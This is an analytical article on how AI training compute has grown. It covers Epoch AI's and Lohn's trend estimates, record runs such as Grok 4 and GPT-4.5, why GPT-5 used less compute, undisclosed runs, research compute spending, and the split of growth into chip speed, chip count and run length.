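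### Lohn's earlier finding

In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) had already found a slowdown after about 2017. He included only models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. A kinked line fit the data better than a straight one by 32 BIC points. Using the Akaike Information Criterion, a similar score that penalizes extra parameters differently, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million.

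This is weak confirmation because Lohn used Epoch AI's database, probably with the old figures for the Go programs. If the record was above 10^23 FLOP from 2017, a model needed more than 10^22 FLOP to qualify, and no model in the current table reached that until September 2019. The Go programs would then have determined the height of the line in late 2017 almost alone. Epoch AI noted that Lohn's rule is more sensitive to outliers than a top-10 rule.

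Lohn attributed the slowdown to rising costs and diminishing returns. Using OpenAI's results for GPT-4 and assuming that the model cost $100 million to train, he calculated that raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million increases the success rate on a set of programming problems from 64% to 74%. A budget of a trillion dollars would raise it to just over 91%. He also noted that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had lengthened, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. He limited his claim to the largest models because growth across all models might be smoother, and he had no representative dataset to test this.

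### Why language models seemed to accelerate

Looking only at language models would have led to the opposite conclusion, because their training compute grew 9.5x a year (90% range 7.4x to 12.2x), more than twice the rate for notable models in general.

Much of this growth was catching up, as the Transformer family shows. When the first Transformer appeared in June 2017, Google's GNMT was the largest model to date in Epoch AI's current table. Less than three years later, the largest model of any kind was GPT-3, a Transformer.

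| | June 2017 (FLOP) | May 2020 (FLOP) | Total rise | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to GPT-3 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 42,000-fold | 36x |
| Largest model of any kind | 6.6 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 47-fold | 3.7x |

The 42,000-fold rise is the product of a 47-fold rise at the frontier and an initial gap of about 890-fold, which Transformers closed. In general, if a new kind of model starts at 1/R of the frontier's compute and catches up in Y years, its yearly growth is the frontier's growth multiplied by R^(1/Y). Here that factor is 890^(1/2.96), or about 9.9, and 9.9 × 3.7 gives 36x a year. Once the gap has closed, the factor disappears. (GNMT also handled language, so strictly it was the Transformer family that caught up.)

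For the top 10 language models, a kinked line beats a straight one in 98% of bootstrap samples. The estimated date of the kink is June 2020, just after GPT-3, with a 90% range from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth after the kink is 5.0x a year, with a range of 3.1x to 7.3x. Allowing a jump as well as a change of slope raises the estimate to 6.7x, and Epoch AI accepted that growth of up to 7x was consistent with the evidence. Across all notable language models, a straight line still scores best, perhaps because developers kept releasing small models alongside the very large ones.

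Catching up also accounts for much of the slowdown that Lohn saw in the GPT series. By current figures, compute grew about 700x a year from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 50x from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 4.5x from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The first two rates were possible only because GPT-1 used nearly 500 times less compute than the largest model of its day, so OpenAI could not have kept them up for long, whatever the returns to scale.

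### Testing the compute overhang

If the slowdown around 2018 was real, Epoch AI's compute overhang would explain it, provided that developers' existing hardware could not handle training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP.

The chips of 2016 are consistent with this. At the speed of the 800 GPUs behind Google's Neural Architecture Search, 10^22 FLOP would have taken about 2,800 GPUs for a month. Going by Epoch AI's worked example for iGPT-L, the same computation with 16-bit arithmetic would take one Nvidia V100, a chip released in 2017, about 3,100 days, or roughly 100 of them a month. But Epoch AI regards 32-bit arithmetic as typical before 2019, and the V100 is about eight times slower at that precision, so the run would need around 800 chips. A run of this size was therefore a serious undertaking in 2018 but fairly modest by 2020.

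An obstacle that disappears within a few years should cause a pause in growth, and the records in the current table look like one. The record rose only from 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in September 2016 to 8.7 × 10^21 in August 2019, then grew 36-fold by May 2020. This pattern rests on very few models, and one large run missing from the table could explain the apparent pause. But each of Epoch AI's curves allows at most one break, so none could show a pause followed by a recovery. A kinked line would average the pause and the recovery into a lower slope after 2018.

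Comparing the number of chips per run before and after 2018 would be a more direct test. Epoch AI later split compute growth into cluster size, chip speed and training time, but only for frontier models developed after 2018, which leaves out the years before the break. In 2024 it wrote that it lacked the information to identify the cause and was "not confident" in the overhang explanation.

Rising cost is the main rival explanation for the slowdown. *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) argued that growth at the pace of the 2010s could not last long. Both explanations predict a slowdown at about the same time. But if rising costs and diminishing returns were already decisive, growth should have kept falling as training runs became more expensive. Epoch AI still estimates that training compute for top-5 language models has grown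 5x a year since 2020.

### How large an acceleration the tests could miss

Epoch AI also measured growth among notable models from February 2022, where the 2022 study ended, to May 2024. The central estimate was 4.4x a year, almost the same as before, but the 90% range ran from 1.5x to 11.8x:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Rise over the 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 2.5-fold |
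| 4.4x | 5.6 months | 28-fold |
| 11.8x | 3.4 months | 260-fold |

Compute growth would have returned to roughly its pre-2010 rate at the low end of the range, and matched the doubling time OpenAI reported in 2018 at the high end. This test would probably have missed an increase in growth from 4x to 8x a year in early 2022.

If developers keep releasing models at a steady rate and the scatter stays the same, the uncertainty in the slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period to the power of 1.5. Given Epoch AI's range, detecting a lasting change from 4.1x to 8x a year would take about three years of data, even if the central estimate matched the true rate exactly. Detecting a change to 6x would take nearly four and a half years.

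The rule that each side of a break must contain at least ten models also limits how late a break can be found among frontier models. In the current table, the last ten frontier models before the end of the analysis date from November 2023 onward, so fitting a kinked line to that list could not have dated an acceleration any later than that month, however sharp it was.

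## Training runs since 2024

Epoch AI's statistical tests covered models up to May 2024. In its current table, the model with the most training compute at that point was Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI has since raised the record tenfold, in two steps in 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known.

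| Record holder | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 24 |

These figures come from Epoch AI's table of notable models, which runs to September 2025. They exclude GPT-4 Turbo, an update that used slightly more training compute than GPT-4. Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record for 14 months before Grok 3 raised it sevenfold. Anyone measuring the trend in January 2025 would therefore have seen stagnation, followed by a sharp rise a month later. Averaged over the whole interval, the record grew 5.0x a year.

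In November 2026, Epoch AI's headline estimate was still that training compute for language models in the top 5 had grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. The estimate probably includes less recent evidence than its date suggests. Epoch AI gives the total rise since 2020 as about 10,000-fold, which growth of 5x a year would reach in 5.7 years, or by autumn 2025. Growth at that rate until November 2026 would have multiplied compute about 60,000 times.

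### Extrapolating from GPT-4

If training compute grows by a factor of g a year from GPT-4's level, then t years after March 2023 the largest run should use 2.1 × 10^25 × g^t FLOP. The middle of Epoch AI's range and its two ends give:

| Growth per year | July 2025 (FLOP) | November 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5.2 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^27 |
| 5x | 8.8 × 10^26 | 7.4 × 10^27 |
| 6x | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 |

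Grok 4 is almost exactly on the 4x-per-year line. It falls below the 5x-per-year line by a factor of 1.8, which is about four months of growth and less than the error of a good estimate. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra instead of GPT-4 reduces the gap to a factor of 1.3. There is therefore no sign that growth sped up or slowed down through July 2025.

If Grok 4 were still the largest training run in November 2026, the record would be one-fifteenth of what growth of 5x a year would have produced, and growth since GPT-4 would have slowed severely, to 2.4x a year. But the known record stopped rising in the same months that estimates stopped, so the apparent slowdown is probably due to missing estimates.

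Growth at individual companies was much less even than the record suggests:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Total rise | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 172-fold | 22x |
| Meta | Llama 2-70B, July 2023 | Llama 4 Behemoth, April 2025 | 64-fold | 11x |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8.5-fold | 3.7x |
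| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 10-fold | 3.2x |

OpenAI held the record in March 2023, and its training compute then grew more slowly than 5x a year. xAI started with about a seventh of GPT-4's compute and overtook everyone. Much of its 22x-a-year growth was therefore catching up, like that of language models before 2020, and can't continue at that rate now that xAI is in the lead. Anthropic's rate depends heavily on which model is used. Epoch AI once speculatively estimated that Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would put Anthropic at about 7x a year. Google is missing because the table has no figure for any of its flagship models after Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024.

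### How firm the largest estimates are

Of the models in the table, only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 used more than three times GPT-4's compute. The trend appears to hold only because of these three runs, and their compute estimates are uncertain.

Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 4 on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It estimated that training took 246 million Nvidia H100 hours and cost about $490 million. Epoch AI warns that the main evidence, xAI's public statements, is often vague. The estimate of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP also looks high for that many hours. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 246 million hours could yield at most 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate implies 57% utilisation. Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50% would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The higher figure could still be right if xAI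 did part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 has changed more, from 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 (three times GPT-4) to 2.1 × 10^26 in the later table (ten times GPT-4). Evidence about the hardware favours the later number. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, the low ends of these ranges give 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the high ends give 4.2 × 10^26, with a geometric midpoint of about 2.0 × 10^26. The earlier estimate is below this whole range.

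### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that post-training had become a better use of compute than pre-training, and that OpenAI could not yet apply it at GPT-4.5's scale.

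Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. A developer using 100 units for pre-training and 1 for post-training would need 200 more units to triple pre-training compute, but only 2 more to triple post-training compute.

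Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

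This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't have time. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs and a large stock of suitable tasks, which take months to design. The trials are slower and more expensive on a large model, because it has to work through every task before it can learn from the result. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build it.

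A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, though Epoch AI gives this less weight. OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a small model to imitate the large one.

GPT-4.5 performed about as well as the older trend predicted, or better, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, in which the blogger tmychow extrapolated from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the pre-training compute. This is evidence against a popular alternative explanation at the time, that pre-training had stopped yielding the expected gains, which GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception seemed to support. The result suggests that pre-training still worked, but post-training had become a cheaper way to improve models. If so, the largest runs should grow again once post-training loses that advantage, whereas they should stay near their 2025 size if pre-training had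 stopped working.

Chips were also scarce. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size the old pattern predicted, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. That would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving users.

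### The best models and the largest ones

GPT-5 was an extreme case, but Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Tripling over that period works out to about 1.6x a year, while growth of 5x a year would have increased compute 56-fold.

Both rates can be correct because they describe different models. The models with the most compute were often not the best. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which it says used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming its rivals. Epoch AI's own table lists Behemoth at only 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, so Grok 3 is a better example of a model with that much compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models of early 2025 and used about 1.6 times GPT-4's compute.

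After the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog. Such disclosures are rare, and this one gives only an upper limit on the model's training compute.

Whether compute growth slowed in 2024 depends on which models are counted. Growth nearly stopped for two years among the models that most people used and that led the benchmarks, but the very largest runs kept growing at roughly the old pace, mainly because of xAI.

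### Whether growth should return to trend

Epoch AI expected the pause among leading models to be short, mainly because post-training could be scaled up without adding much to total compute only while it was a small part of that total. It cites an estimate that reinforcement-learning compute was growing tenfold every four months. xAI's claims for Grok 4 fit that pace. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that the company had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, released less than five months earlier.

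At tenfold every four months, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training catches up with it in eight months:

| Months | Pre-training (units) | Post-training (units) | Total after tripling post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 103 (up 2%) |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 130 (up 18%) |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 400 (up 100%) |

From then on, tripling post-training compute again costs as much as tripling pre-training compute would have. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought post-training compute could keep growing at this pace for little more than a year. After that, it could grow no faster than the overall budget, and developers would again have a reason to spend on pre-training.

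Developers also kept adding chips in new data centres through 2024 and 2025 while their best models stayed about the same size, so the largest possible training run grew faster than the largest actual one. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI concluded that the next flagship, GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It was less sure how long renewed growth would last, and named high-quality pre-training data and tasks for reinforcement learning as possible bottlenecks.

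OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Later that month Epoch AI named Grok 4 as the largest known run, so it had evidently not estimated a larger figure for Astra, and the prediction is still open. A return to the old pattern of GPT releases is unlikely in any case. As You told Transformer, a hundredfold increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considered unrealistic. With three years between generations, capacity would need to grow just under fivefold a year.

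The shift to reinforcement learning also distorts the measurements. Models spend most of this training generating attempts one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training but 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning (1 to 10% in their appendix). A developer who moves chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning can therefore record fewer FLOP with the same hardware and spending.

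### Undisclosed runs

After Grok 4, the table lists seven more models up to September 2025, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. All seven used less compute than GPT-4. Their makers publish enough for an estimate, while the makers of the largest models mostly don't, so these figures are not evidence that the frontier moved backwards.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, but eight of them have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For earlier models whose developers didn't disclose compute, Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores. It used models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then read off the compute implied by each undisclosed model's scores. In a test on models with known compute, these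 estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores fails for reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on the extra compute they use while answering. It also overestimates compute as training methods improve, because newer models need less of it to reach the same score. Epoch AI therefore declined to apply the method to o1, o3 or Google's newer models, and public estimates became scarcer while the industry was changing how it trained models.

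The remaining evidence is mostly informed guesswork. A comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. That would be 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the same as the two Grok models.

The best-known guess for 2026 is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that it took about 10^27 FLOP to train. That would be twice as much as Grok 4, but not above the trend. Growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 would reach 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026, and 4x a year would reach 1.5 × 10^27. The guess implies growth of 3.5x a year since GPT-4. Mythos could still be on Epoch AI's trend, because a line fitted through the top 5 models is lower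 than one drawn through record holders, but the guess is too speculative to show whether it is on the trend or below it.

Anthropic's own training compute would have grown faster, by about 7x a year, from 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 10^27. This may help explain the unusually large gain in capability that Anthropic measured. Part of the growth was again catching up, since Claude 3 Opus used a third as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Greenblatt's guess also seems to conflict with You's late-2025 forecast that no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would appear before 2027, although Greenblatt's total could include a good deal of post-training.

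Hardware limits how large an unannounced run could be. The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation it could perform 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP a day in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take it less than three weeks, so unannounced runs of that size are plausible. A run of 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP, the size on the 5x line, would occupy the whole site for nearly five months, and the model would still have to be released by November. That would have been an extraordinary commitment, but it can't be ruled out, because developers can also combine sites or use lower precision.

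Epoch AI's database also shows no sign of a run far larger than Grok 4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in the database month by month, and as of July 2026 the maximum was only about ten times the cost of GPT-4. A run far larger than Grok 4 would probably have raised that maximum. However, the chart includes only runs whose cost Epoch AI had been able to estimate.

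The missing runs are therefore consistent with anything from a marked slowdown to roughly steady growth, but much less consistent with an acceleration. If growth had sped up to 8x a year from GPT-4's level, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10^28 FLOP by November 2026. Colossus 2 could not have finished a run of that size in two years.

Epoch AI projected that, on existing trends, about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its table, which runs to September 2025, lists three. Anyone checking the projection will have to estimate the compute of models whose developers don't disclose it.

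### Final runs as a share of research compute

All of these figures exclude the compute developers use before the final training run to test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of models it released or announced, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

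The estimate starts from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, whose figures for that year included projections for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed the amortization period was two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Assuming four years would raise the total for training and research compute to $7 billion and lower the share spent on final training runs to about 7%.

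Evidence from other companies arrived in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their compute spending. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of each company's final runs:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training Z.ai's GLM 4.5 took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. On H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100, this would take 4.9 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and cost about $10 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu allowed for a range of prices and utilisations, and matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later.

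| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes their research costs. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

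Because the final run is such a small share of total research compute, the two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch therefore considers it likely that developing GPT-5 took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. The small share also means that a developer could make its final runs several times larger without buying more chips, by cutting back on experiments.

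Measuring developers' total compute has become more practical. In 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of all the compute that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). The estimates don't depend on what a developer discloses about any particular model, but they combine the compute used for research and training with the compute used to serve users.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, blurs the boundary of the final run itself. Generating a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter of the larger "teacher" model, and training on it costs 6 per parameter of the smaller "student". When the teacher has more than three times as many parameters, writing the data takes more compute than learning from it. Suppose that a student with 100 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens from a teacher with a trillion parameters, which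 itself trained on 10 trillion tokens:

| What the estimate includes | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Also generating the data | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Also training the teacher | 6.5 × 10^25 |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 50, and each is a defensible measure of the compute the student required. If developers increasingly train large models to teach small ones, counting only the student's compute will understate growth. Counting the teacher's full compute for every student would overstate it, because several students can share one teacher.

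Outsiders can seldom tell which models this affects. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

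## Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The hardware formula for estimating a single training run also shows where growth comes from:

training compute = speed per chip × number of chips × running time × utilisation

When several of these quantities grow at once, their yearly growth factors multiply. If chips become 1.5x as fast in a year and developers use twice as many of them, compute grows 3x. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, log 3 = log 1.5 + log 2, so the growth can be divided between the two causes. Log 1.5 is 37% of log 3, so faster chips account for 37% of the growth and additional chips for the other 63%.

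### Epoch AI's decomposition

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for 63 frontier models (top 10) released since 2018. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of estimates from 500 random resamples of the models.

| | Growth per year | Range | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 41% |
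| Running time | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 33% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74–4.62x | – |

To get the shares, divide the logarithm of each factor's growth by the sum of all three. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The growth rates of the three factors multiply to about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x for compute itself, because some data are missing. Developers may disclose the type of chip for one model and the running time for another, so each trend comes from a different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the factors model by model, using only models for which it knew all three, the product grew 4.27x a year (3.58–4.93x), which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x.

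The model-by-model product matches without utilisation, so utilisation isn't needed to explain the gap. It rose about 1.1x a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would be enough to raise 3.6x to 4.0x, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small. It also couldn't drive growth for long, because a run at 40% utilisation that improved by 1.1x a year would reach the maximum of 100% in less than ten years.

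The ranges for chip numbers and running time overlap, so the order of the factors is less certain than the shares suggest. Among models in the top 5, the share for chip numbers rises to 48%. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year, which the history of the chips may explain.

### Faster chips

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025 and traced their gains in speed to several causes. Manufacturers made transistors smaller, which let them fit more on a chip. Nvidia also added circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), the main operation in neural networks. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Each of the Tensor Cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017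 could perform 64 of each per cycle, enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third.

Lower-precision number formats also made chips faster. A 16-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 32-bit one, and the circuits that process it are smaller. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI's chip-speed trend includes this gain, because it uses each chip's peak speed for the number format used in the training run.

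Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 62% a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 41%. Most of the difference probably comes from the periods they cover. Native 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 together raised speed roughly tenfold, and Epoch AI's series starts just afterwards. From the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022, peak speed rose from 1.25 × 10^14 to 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.5x a year. Specialised circuits therefore gave chip speed a one-off jump, after which it grew more slowly. This would also explain why Epoch AI's estimate is higher when the analysis starts in 2017.

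Whether added computing power counts as a faster chip or as more chips depends partly on packaging. A single piece of silicon can't get much larger with current equipment, so since 2024 Nvidia has joined several pieces into one GPU, which Del Sozzo and colleagues count as one chip. The power draw of Nvidia's top chip also rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

Peak speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its main memory. For the best chip of each year, 16-bit speed rose 69% a year while bandwidth rose 30%. Utilisation should therefore have fallen unless developers found ways to fetch less data. In Epoch AI's small sample, utilisation rose slightly, which suggests that they did.

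### More chips

The growth in chip numbers fits the few runs with known hardware. Google's Neural Architecture Search used 800 GPUs in 2016, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 40,000 to 100,000 for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Between those two projects, the number of chips grew 1.6x to 1.8x a year.

A training cluster's computing power is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips, so it should have grown 1.41 × 1.69 = 2.4x a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate in a separate dataset, in which the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5x a year since 2019. After years of such growth, xAI's Colossus could repeat GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours.

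Developers need servers and networking as well as chips to build a larger cluster. Cottier and colleagues found that, on average, chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs, the rest of the servers 29% and the network that connects them 17%. Developers therefore spend about as much on the equipment around the chips as on the chips themselves. The chips must also share the work efficiently, which depends as much on training methods as on the network.

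### Longer runs

Running for longer is the simplest way to get more compute from a cluster, because the developer doesn't have to buy anything. AlexNet took less than a week to train in 2012, and GPT-3 took about two weeks in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training time for language models in the top 5 has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% range 1.3x to 1.5x). The trend line reaches about four months in February 2025, which is within Epoch AI's estimate of 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5.

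Developers regularly save a model's state during long runs so that they can replace broken hardware and resume. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, failures meant that training never ran for more than a day or two at a time.

Even with perfect hardware, a developer shouldn't let runs get longer indefinitely. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget that wants the best possible model by a deadline. Starting later leaves less time for training but lets the developer buy better chips and use better training methods.

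Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g a year. A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than those available at the end. What it achieves is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest where its derivative, (1 − gL) × e^(−gL), is zero, so the best run length is L = 1/g, which gets shorter as progress gets faster.

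In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues put the rate for chips at 0.281 a year, which alone would allow runs of up to 3.6 years. Adding their estimate for better methods, 0.541, cut the limit to 1.2 years. Epoch AI has since updated the inputs to 1.35x a year for price-performance and 3x a year for methods. The combined rate is now ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, which gives a limit of 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% range is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate at which methods improve is uncertain.

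Nine months is not a sharp limit, however. With Epoch AI's central values, the formula gives:

| Length of run | Result compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A developer who trains for a year wastes only 6% of the budget, which a competitor might not notice, but training for two years would waste more than half of it.

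If a developer has to buy every chip at the start, a growing budget gives it another reason to wait. Epoch AI leaves this out of its updated estimate, reasoning that developers can add new chips during a run. But they may not be able to change the training method during the run, and in May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case with new chips and a fixed method. With their original inputs, the best run length fell from 1.2 years to 10.2 months, because much of the hardware arrives late and then runs an outdated method. With Epoch AI's newer inputs and budgets that grow 2.5x to 3.5x a year, the same equation gives between six and seven months instead of 8.6.

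The argument is weaker for developers who rent chips, because they could wait until just before the deadline and rent a very large number for a short time. That works only for runs that need a small part of the available capacity, so it matters little for the largest ones. The fixed deadline may also seem artificial, since many developers would wait longer for a better model. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start at different times, and that the largest model released in any quarter will tend to come from whoever started closest to the best moment.

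On current trends, Epoch AI expects running time to reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. If the limit were six to seven months, the trend line would have reached it around the middle of 2026. Running time may therefore already have stopped contributing to growth, but too few developers disclose their running times to tell.

### What the runs cost

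Using more chips for longer costs more money. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out, and they count the value lost during a training run as part of the run's cost. By this method, the hardware and energy used to train GPT-4 cost about $40 million, although buying the hardware cost about $800 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has grown about 3.5x a year, but publishes no error range. Cottier and colleagues earlier estimated 2.4x a year, based on top-10 models released up to 2023. Their estimate rose to 3.0x when they left out models that ran on Google's TPUs, whose cost they had to estimate. Epoch's estimate and theirs may cover different models, so the difference between them is weak evidence that spending growth has sped up.

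The individual costs that Epoch AI publishes, in 2023 dollars, fall between the two. GPT-3 cost $2 million, GPT-4 $40 million and Grok 4 $500 million:

| | Compute growth per year | Cost growth per year | Growth in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 4.2x | 2.9x | 1.4x |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.9x | 3.0x | 1.3x |
| Epoch AI's current trends | 5x | 3.5x | 1.4x |

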